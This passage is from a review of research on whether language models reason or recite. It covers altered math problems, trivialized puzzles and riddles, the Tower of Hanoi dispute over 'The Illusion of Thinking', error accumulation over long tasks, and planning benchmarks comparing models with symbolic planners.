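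Some of the 2024 errors are hard to excuse in this way. One question gives the current prices of school supplies, asks what Liam should pay now, and adds the irrelevant detail that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off the current prices. *BanglaMATH* (2025) also found that irrelevant details in Bengali school problems misled Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.

Filtering can also make a drop larger. *GSM-SEM* (2026) tested newer models on reworded GSM8K problems and applied increasingly strict filters to the variants. GPT-4.1's drop was 2.8% with no filter and 12.2% with the strictest one. Grok 3's rose from a non-significant 1.1% to 14%. A headline figure for either model would depend heavily on which variants the researchers kept.

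### Newly written problems

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without templates or help from language models. They called the set GSM1k and matched it to GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

The researchers also tested whether the new problems were harder. Given five problems, one of them new, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets. Extra difficulty therefore probably doesn't explain lower scores on the new problems.

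The worst-affected models lost 8 points on the new problems, while the leading models lost little or nothing. With sets this large, the margin of error on the gap is a little over two points for a model scoring around 90%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the larger losses too. Models that gave GSM8K's test questions a higher probability, a sign that they had seen the text, tended to lose more.

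This is better evidence of contamination than a drop on *GSM-Symbolic*, but although memorization inflated Phi-2's score, it did not account for most of it. The model lost 6 points on the new problems and still solved more than half of them, which it could not have memorized.

### Familiar tasks with different rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of a task instead of its details. One task was addition in base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. A model that recites ordinary arithmetic would answer 62. The other ten tasks included chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and a version of the programming language Python that counts list items from one instead of zero.

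GPT-4 and three other models of early 2023 did much worse under the new rules, though they usually still beat chance. To check that the models had understood the change, Wu's group also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the main task.

Models seemed to do better with more common rules. They added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Giving GPT-4 sixteen worked examples narrowed the gap between its performance in base 10 and in other bases, but did not close it.

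Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the altered tasks may be inherently harder. For instance, a musician may find a note in an unfamiliar key by first recalling it in the usual one, which adds a step. The team expected people to cope with the new rules given enough time, but did not test this on anyone. They also found that models that did better on a normal task usually did better on its altered version, and concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist. In a related method, planning researchers disguise a known task by renaming its parts.

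### Puzzles made trivial

If an altered problem is easier than the original, a model's failure on it can't be blamed on added difficulty. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) introduced UNPUZZLES, a set of 97 well-known puzzles with small edits that make the answers obvious. One of the original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each can meet a yellow one, and all of them become maroon.

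Every model, including the reasoning models, did worse on the easy versions. To find out whether the resemblance to a famous puzzle caused the drop, Malek's team also rewrote 64 of the easy versions in a new setting with the same logic. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams.

| Model | 97 puzzles: original | 97 puzzles: trivialized | 64 puzzles: original | 64 puzzles: trivialized | 64 puzzles: trivialized, new setting |
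|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in the second test did better in the new setting, which suggests that the familiar wording had misled them. A single model's improvement could be chance, since o1's gain of 9 points amounts to about six questions. That gain was also only a third of the 27 points o1 had lost, so the wording may not be the whole explanation.

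The models' solutions are more direct evidence of recall. In 38 of o1's 97 answers to the easy versions, the graders found material from the original puzzle, and 22 of these answers were wrong and followed the original solution almost exactly. When o3 and R1 were wrong, they usually gave the right answer to the original puzzle.

o3 lost 13 points in the first test and none in the second, so the effect on it is less clear. The two sets of scores can't come from the same grading of the same answers, because o3 missed about 12 of the 97 original puzzles in the first test but about 17 of the 64 in the second. Different grading may explain the discrepancy, since people graded the first test and the 64 puzzles were chosen for answers that a program could check.

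A model might also detect the change and treat it as a mistake. Someone who quotes a famous puzzle with one number wrong has more often misremembered it than made it trivial on purpose. Answering the original puzzle would then be a reasonable guess, although a careful solver would mention the discrepancy. A simple test would be to tell the model that the wording is intentional.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) took more care to avoid ambiguity. They wrote 149 variants of 25 puzzles and reworded a variant whenever a model found a valid answer they hadn't intended. Eleven models, most of them from late 2024 to mid-2025, were close to perfect on the original puzzles but did worse than people on the variants. Better prompts helped but didn't close the gap.

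### People and models on the same riddles

Any comparison between an original and an altered problem assumes that a good reasoner would do equally well on both. Mirzadeh's group wrote that a schoolchild with real understanding would vary less than the models did, but tested no children. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) tested both people and models on a growth problem from psychology with the numbers changed. The models' accuracy fell sharply, while people's did not fall significantly.

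*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison. In one of its 30 riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A group of 100 people scored 50.5% and 80.5%, respectively.

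To measure memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Chance or general difficulty would not easily explain these opposite trends, so they are stronger evidence of recall than the drop in accuracy itself.

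The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, while the models knew many of them. People who know the horse answer by heart might also give it too quickly. All the models ran with their reasoning mode off and had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The results therefore show that models from 2026 still make this mistake when they answer quickly, but the study didn't test how often they make it when they can reason at length. Even under these conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized that there was no trick.

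People can also overlook what a question says. In *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers* (2024), students given no warning spotted only 21% of the math problems that made no sense.

### What large and small drops show

A large drop in a model's score on altered problems, if it exceeds chance, shows that the model is sensitive to whatever the researchers changed. To attribute the drop to memory, they need evidence that harder problems alone wouldn't produce, such as the model giving the old answer to the new question. Even then, the drop doesn't measure how much of the original score came from memory, because a model may be able to solve a puzzle and still recite its famous solution when the wording is familiar.

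A small drop shows that the score doesn't depend much on the feature that changed. GPT-4o scored almost the same on the original and altered school problems, so it had not simply memorized 100 answers. But the templates keep the sentences and the order of the steps, so a model that had learned a separate procedure for each question would do just as well. Newly written problems are a better test for such learned procedures, provided they stay out of the training data. Apple has published its main set of altered questions, and Scale AI committed to releasing GSM1k by June 2025, so the training data of newer models may include both.

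## Answer format and length: the puzzle experiments of 2025

Increasing a puzzle's size makes the solution longer but keeps the rules the same. This avoids the problem with changing the wording, which can mislead a model in ways that are hard to interpret. In June 2025 a team at Apple, including some of the researchers behind *GSM-Symbolic*, tested reasoning models this way. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that accuracy falls to zero beyond a certain size, and suggested that current models may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Critics replied the same month that the test itself had caused the failures.

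### Four puzzles of adjustable size

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a row with one free space, by sliding or jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat; no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
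| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n |

A simulator checked every answer move by move. Solutions did not have to be the shortest possible, but one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The researchers analysed 25 answers per model for each puzzle and size, and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary counterpart, V3.

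On the smallest puzzles, models without long reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both scored zero on the largest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, but reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight.

The chains of thought got longer as the puzzles grew, but began to shorten near the size where the model stopped succeeding, even though it was usually far below the token limit. This decline was most pronounced in o3-mini and less so in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues also checked the trial solutions inside Claude's reasoning. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a right solution early and then went on to try wrong ones. On harder puzzles it found the right solution late, and on puzzles past the size where it stopped succeeding,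 it found none.

### Whether the answers were too long

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote, Lawsen (2025) argued that the Tower of Hanoi test failed to distinguish reasoning from writing out the moves. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so the 4,095 moves for 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit, but the 8,191 moves for 13 disks need about 82,000, which exceeds it. Apple's revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

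This limit cannot explain a collapse at eight or nine disks, where the answer needs only about 2,600 to 5,100 tokens. Lawsen's first version assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and he corrected the calculation. He now argues that models stop before reaching the limit. As evidence, he quotes an answer from someone else's replication that ends "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

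Shojaee and colleagues replied by looking at where the first wrong move occurred. If a model had only cut its answer short, its list of moves would be correct but unfinished. But the simulator typically found a wrong move within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks, and around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight. This is strong evidence that most of the failures were mistakes rather than shortened answers.

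Lawsen also changed the answer format. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" with fewer than 5,000 tokens, but gives neither the success rates nor the number of trials. He says in a footnote that his budget did not allow enough trials for a statistically powerful result.

Using 15 disks also makes this test look harder than it is, because the usual program is a few lines long and works for any number of disks. Models have almost certainly seen it in training. Shojaee and colleagues make this point in defending their ban on tools, which they compare to a mathematics exam that requires students to integrate by hand. The Lua test is good evidence that the models know the procedure, but it doesn't show whether they can carry it out themselves.

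### Impossible crossings and easy long ones

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was more damaging. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but Apple had included such puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures. Lawsen writes that the models got zeros for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", although he gives no example of a model doing so. Apple removed these puzzles from the revised paper.

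The revised paper also points out that most models had already collapsed at three pairs with a boat that holds two. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, and models made their first mistake as early as move 4, so neither an impossible task nor a long answer can explain this failure.

It does support another of Lawsen's objections, that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move. River Crossing and Blocks World offer more choices, and a legal move can lead to a dead end. Lawsen adds that Apple's prompt for Blocks World asked for the shortest solution, which can be much harder to find than any solution at all. The revised paper's prompt no longer asks for the shortest one. Shojaee and colleagues agree that solution length can't be used to compare difficulty between puzzles, and say they use puzzle size mainly to track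 how a model behaves within each one. They suspect that the models saw few River Crossing puzzles with many pairs during training.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles, with ten attempts at each. The model reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It used the most tokens and succeeded least often on puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. It had little difficulty with two-person boat puzzles, which are solvable only up to three pairs. The failure Apple reported at three pairs may therefore have been a weakness of the models it tested.

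The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can return to fetch the next. Repeating this takes everyone across in 197 crossings without separating any actor from their agent. A boat for three cannot hold two pairs, so the solution has to separate actors from their agents at some points without breaking the rule. Gemini's success with 100 pairs is evidence that it could keep up a simple routine for about 200 moves. Its trouble with five pairs is evidence that a leading model of 2025 could still fail to find a solution when few sequences of moves worked.

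### A thousand moves without a mistake

Difficulty finding the solution probably doesn't explain why the models failed at larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. When Shojaee and colleagues put the standard procedure in the prompt, the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The team found this surprising because they expected carrying out a known procedure to take less computation than discovering one. But supplying the procedure would make little difference if the models already knew it and failed to carry it out.

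They report the same result for Checker Jumping to show that the Tower of Hanoi is not a special case. But the procedure they supplied for Checker Jumping tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have to search for the solution, which weakens the comparison. *LEAD* (2026) uses a cleaner design, in which the prompt gives the best strategy for both puzzles and the model has to write down the position after each move. Researchers can then distinguish a wrongly chosen move from a mistake in keeping track of the pieces.

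Even a small error rate per move makes a long answer likely to contain a mistake. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the other moves. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks needs 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 moves, so the chance of a faultless answer is 0.999^1023, or about 36%. The same multiplication made exact-match scores jump in the dispute over emergent abilities.

| Disks | Moves | Faultless at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
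|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

If a model is equally accurate at every move, adding a disk roughly squares its chance of solving the puzzle, because the number of moves roughly doubles. The share of puzzles it solves can therefore collapse as disks are added, even if it gets no worse at individual moves. The collapse that Shojaee and colleagues report for R1 at nine disks is consistent with this. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate, it would solve only about 3% of nine-disk puzzles and would have a 43% chance of failing all of 25 attempts.

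A constant error rate, however, doesn't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. If every move carried the same risk of error, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random token choice caused the collapse, by having R1 always pick the most probable token. R1 then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This makes random choice an unlikely cause, but it does not rule out small errors in the network's calculations, which remain without the randomness.

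### Whether mistakes are independent

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested execution on a task that requires no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each word a number. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models tested, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

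Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the errors did not occur independently at a constant rate. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect with an error-free history, but still did worse when the history contained mistakes.

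Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their earlier chains of thought were no longer in the prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether a mistake early in one long chain of thought makes later mistakes more likely.

Sinha's team also measured how many additions newer models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Small differences in accuracy per step can produce gaps this large. If errors are independent, a model with accuracy p per step has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error, which is about 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. But addition is easier to organize than the Tower of Hanoi, because a model can add the numbers in any order.

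Errors may also be connected in a way that makes short answers more likely to be correct than simple multiplication suggests. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. They found that multiplying independent chances fitted the results poorly. They suggest that small inaccuracies in how the network's attention relates tokens add up over a long text until the model produces a wrong token.

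Their formula has two adjustable numbers, the noise per token, r, and the number of directions an error can plausibly take. With two directions, it simplifies to accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)), where c is the length of the task. If r is set so that a model completes a 1,023-move task 36% of the time, as in the earlier example, it completes a 255-move task 99.9% of the time. If errors were independent, that figure would be 77%. The formula therefore predicts that accuracy stays nearly perfect over a wide range of task lengths, then falls steeply.

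Raju and Netrapalli asked models for the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, numbering the disks in random order to prevent memorized answers. They also told the models how to choose the disk for each move. When the move number is written in binary, the position of its last 1, counting from the right, identifies the disk. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and the formula fitted the curve. This supports their view that the models failed because errors accumulated, not because they lacked a solution. It is weaker evidence for their account of how errors accumulate, since a version of the formula with a different assumption about this fitted about as well.

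### Dividing the work

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether output length alone explained the earlier failures on the Tower of Hanoi. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, giving it the current position before each request. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. They conclude that limits of "cognition" also contributed to the earlier failures. But the eight-disk puzzle needs at least 255 correct moves, and at 99% accuracy per move the model would finish it only 8% of the time.

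Two of their other observations are harder to attribute to occasional slips. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal. When a single copy worked in steps, it wrote fewer tokens per request on puzzles too large for it to solve, although each request required only a few moves. Lawsen's explanation, that models shorten their work to avoid a long answer, does not account for this drop.

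In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided the work further and added error correction. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Each call to the model requested one move and the resulting position, which a program passed on to the next call. For each move, the program repeated the call until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. It also discarded answers with suspicious features, such as a wrong format, that often accompany wrong reasoning. Relatively small models without long reasoning were good enough.

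If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right move with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). At 99% accuracy per vote, a lead of four reduces the error rate to about one in 96 million moves. A run of a million moves would then have about a 99% chance of containing no errors. These figures assume that separate calls make independent mistakes. Voting on every move matters, because Sinha's team found that a majority vote over complete answers helped only slightly.

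Meyerson's result shows that a model can supply each of the million moves when a surrounding program tracks the position and corrects errors. This is consistent with Apple's finding that a model working alone breaks down much sooner, but it undermines the inference that the breakdown shows a lack of reasoning ability. On the Tower of Hanoi, Apple had mostly found that models fail to execute a long procedure reliably. This limitation matters to anyone who needs the model to work alone, but it isn't evidence that the model cannot find the solution.

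The other puzzles support different conclusions. The zeros for six or more pairs in River Crossing came from a flaw in the test. The failures at three pairs, and on Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour (only 24 moves), look more like failures to find a solution. In these cases, Apple's evidence of a weakness in the models of early 2025 is stronger than Lawsen allows.

### Newer models

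Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the experiment to nine puzzles and six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. They sorted the puzzles into five or six difficulty levels. Accuracy still fell steeply, most of all between levels 3 and 4, but stronger models generally stayed accurate up to a higher level. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. On River Crossing, these two remained stable while the other models frequently failed from level 2 on. A model that did well on one puzzle did not always do well on others. At level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse, and almost every model failed at Sudoku from the first level.

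These results confirm that the drop is not limited to the models of early 2025, but they don't identify its cause. Apple used "collapse" for any fall in accuracy to near zero. In their 2026 study, Utsho and colleagues record a "collapse" when a model gives no complete, readable solution within its token budget, and count a complete but wrong answer separately as a failure. An answer cut off for length would therefore count as a collapse in their study, so Lawsen's objection applies more directly to those collapses than to the early wrong moves that Apple found.

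## Newer models and disguised tasks: can language models plan?

The Tower of Hanoi and Blocks World are small examples of planning problems, a large class for which researchers in automated planning have a common formal language, standard test sets and dedicated software. Language models did very badly on such problems between 2022 and 2024, but some models from 2025 and 2026 do about as well as the software. The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore a good example of how an unchanged headline holds up as models change.

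### Planning tasks and how to check a plan

A formal planning task consists of a start state, a set of possible actions and a goal. The state is a list of facts, such as "the red block is on the blue block". Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true beforehand, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. In Blocksworld, the planning version of the block puzzle, the hand must be holding a block to put it down. Afterwards the hand is empty and the block is on the table with nothing on top. Researchers usually write the rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) and call each set of rules a domain. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to the goal, and a planner is a program that searches for one.

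A program can check a plan mechanically. It confirms that the list of facts includes the first action's preconditions, updates the list with that action's effects, and moves on to the next action. The plan is valid if every action is allowed at its step and the goal is true at the end. Finding a plan can be far harder, because the number of possible states grows very quickly with the number of objects.

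*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan has four actions: take yellow off orange, put yellow down, pick up orange and stack it on red. GPT-4's plan also reached the goal, but it had six actions because it included taking red off blue and putting it on the table. This plan succeeds in satisficing planning, which accepts any valid plan, but fails in optimal planning, which requires the best plan by some measure, such as the fewest actions.

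### The results behind "can't plan"

Most early claims about planning by language models came from everyday tasks, where a model might simply recall how people usually do things. Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench to avoid this problem. Programs generate its tasks from formal rules, translate them into English and check the answers. Its first two domains were Blocksworld and Logistics, which involves delivering packages.

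PlanBench also includes disguised versions of both domains, which replace the usual names with misleading words or random strings. The rules and solutions stay the same, so a planner does equally well on either version, but a model that relies on training text about stacking blocks should do much worse on the disguised one.

By September 2024, when Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, published an update, the difference was stark. They used 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. These are the results for prompts without a worked example:

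| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

Language models are good at translating between equivalent descriptions, so the researchers also gave GPT-4 the key for translating the disguised problem back into an ordinary one. If GPT-4 could combine this translation with its usual planning, it should have come close to its usual score, but it got only 10%. Valmeekam and colleagues argued that models like this work by "approximate retrieval", which roughly means producing plans similar to ones they have seen.

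Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that a language model should not plan alone but could still help. In their LLM-Modulo design, the model generates a plan and a reliable checker tests it, and these steps repeat until a plan passes. The system can fail to find a plan, but it never returns an invalid one. It reached 82% on a subset of the Blocksworld problems and 70% in Logistics. Another option is to have the model translate a request into PDDL and give the result to a planner.

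The reasoning model o1-preview, then a week old, was a partial exception. It solved 98% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and still solved 37% when the names were random strings. But it solved only 24% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of at least 20 steps. When the researchers made problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal, o1-preview recognized 27% of them as impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54%. With random strings, it also called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

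Fast Downward, a free, conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem and cost $42 per hundred. Valmeekam's group suspected that OpenAI had limited how long this early version could reason, which may have lowered its scores.

### Competition tasks for newer models

In November 2025, the first version of the study by Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 matched LAMA, a planner often used as a baseline. They have since added newer models. Their test has 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, and is much harder than PlanBench. Its largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some tasks have plans of more than 1,000 steps.

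Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes to avoid. It had one attempt and no tools. The planners had 30 minutes per task. A standard program checked every plan, and any valid plan counted.

| Model or planner | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
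| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar had each won a track of the 2023 competition, so they are strong baselines. Still, Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is only three percentage points, and it depends on the choice of domains. Gemini beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in the other four. It solved 44 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 23 in Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children with allergies, but 16 to 31 in Rovers, which involves coordinating planetary vehicles. Leaving out either Childsnack or Spanner, a domain about collecting tools, would put Scorpion Maidu ahead. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini did. The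 results support the word "rival" in the paper's title better than they support any ranking.

These results also show that the models can produce long plans. Several plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729. A model that got each step right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a plan of that length less than one time in five.

The disguised tasks are the better test of the retrieval explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks with the original names and only 14 fewer when random strings replaced them all. The disguise hurt the other models more. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks, and R1 about two-fifths fewer. Most of these models evidently still get some help from the meaning of words.

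In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified a disguised domain from the structure of the rules. For example, it recognized Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, from a grid of squares with movable objects. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. When it identified a domain, it could have used strategies from its training data.

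Gemini solved a net seven fewer tasks when they were disguised, both in the domains it recognized and in the four it did not, where its total fell from 141 to 134 of 180. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost many more tasks in the unrecognized domains, so this is strong evidence against recall of whole domains as the explanation. However, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) report in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that the public version of Google's software returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, so Gemini may have recognized a domain without this appearing in the summary.

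The cost objection from 2024 still applies. The planners ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory, and when they solved a task, they typically did so within seconds. R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialized chips, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. A planner is therefore usually the better choice for a company that already has its problem in PDDL, but this isn't evidence that language models cannot plan.

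### Shortest plans, Sokoban and prompts

Corrêa's group accepted any valid plan, and they consider planners still decisively better at finding shortest ones. Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this on Blocksworld tasks built so that the length of the shortest plan follows from a formula. Every block on top of a goal block has to go to the table, which takes two actions. Each goal block except the lowest then takes two more to put in place:

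shortest length = 2 × (blocks covering the goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

In one task, block 3 has to end up on block 16. Seven blocks are stacked on top of block 3 and three on top of block 16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

The abstract reports that models track the optimal length "with near-perfect precision". But in the test where the number of goal blocks grew, Gemini 3 Pro solved about 58% of the tasks and found the shortest plan for only 21%, so just over a third of its valid plans were as short as possible. When each tower contained two goal blocks instead of one, it solved as many tasks but found the shortest plan for only 10%, and its plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. Elsewhere the paper describes Gemini's successful plans in the first test as strictly optimal, which is hard to reconcile with the 21%.

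Gemini solved tasks with over 100 goal blocks, while LAMA ran into trouble at about 25. A planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none, but it had only 60 seconds per task. The tasks are also easier when each tower is treated as a separate small problem. Gemini apparently found this approach, which is impressive, but its advantage may not extend to tasks that are harder to divide.

The results on Sokoban look much worse. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced the game to a straight corridor with one player, one box and one goal, where the only solution is to keep moving towards the goal. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B did worse and worse once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and the abstract suggests "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity".

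A corridor offers no choices, so it hardly tests planning. Monti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to counting. The models saw the corridor as a row of typed characters and had to work out its length, and an answer with one move too many or too few scored zero. On long corridors, the models also often repeated themselves until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Corrêa's Sokoban tasks had up to 78 boxes, but each square has a name in PDDL, so the models didn't have to count characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of those 45 tasks, and the best planner solved 22.

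The same study also found problems with the alternative of letting models help planners. GPT-5-mini wrote a PDDL description of each corridor and passed it to a planner, which improved the results only modestly. Errors in the description stopped the planner in just 7 of 320 trials. More often, the description was valid PDDL for a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner solved the wrong problem. A checker would not catch this mistake, because it only tests whether the plan fits the description.

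The format of the task also matters in the most sceptical recent study, *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025), which was revised in October 2026 to include GPT 6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study found no clear evidence that language models derive plans logically. On average, only 3.55 actions in a model's plan could be carried out, while the shortest valid plans averaged 9.47 actions.

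That average combines results from the three leading models and four small open ones, across four kinds of prompt. With PDDL prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% or 100% of the tasks in four of the five test sets. One of those sets was Logistics, where it solved none of the tasks when the prompt was in plain English. On the larger Blocksworld set, it solved 100% of the tasks with PDDL or with an English prompt that asked it to track the state, but 0% with an English prompt containing one ordinary worked example.

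Some of these zeros are probably spurious. With the last of those prompts, GPT 6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from three different companies, got identical averages on every published measure of how their plans went wrong. A fault in the prompts or the scoring could produce that, whereas independent planning errors would not. Given one worked example, Gemini solved only 34% of the three-block puzzles, yet essentially every action it wrote was correct and in the right place. Its plans were on average 2.7 actions too short, possibly because something cut them off.

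Other failures are harder to dismiss. In a domain about pointing satellites, GPT 6 Sol solved every task when it was written in PDDL, but only 34% when the prompt was in English with one example. Almost all of its English plans obeyed the rules, but many did not reach the goal. The leading models may therefore still depend on a precise description of the task, which many users could not supply.

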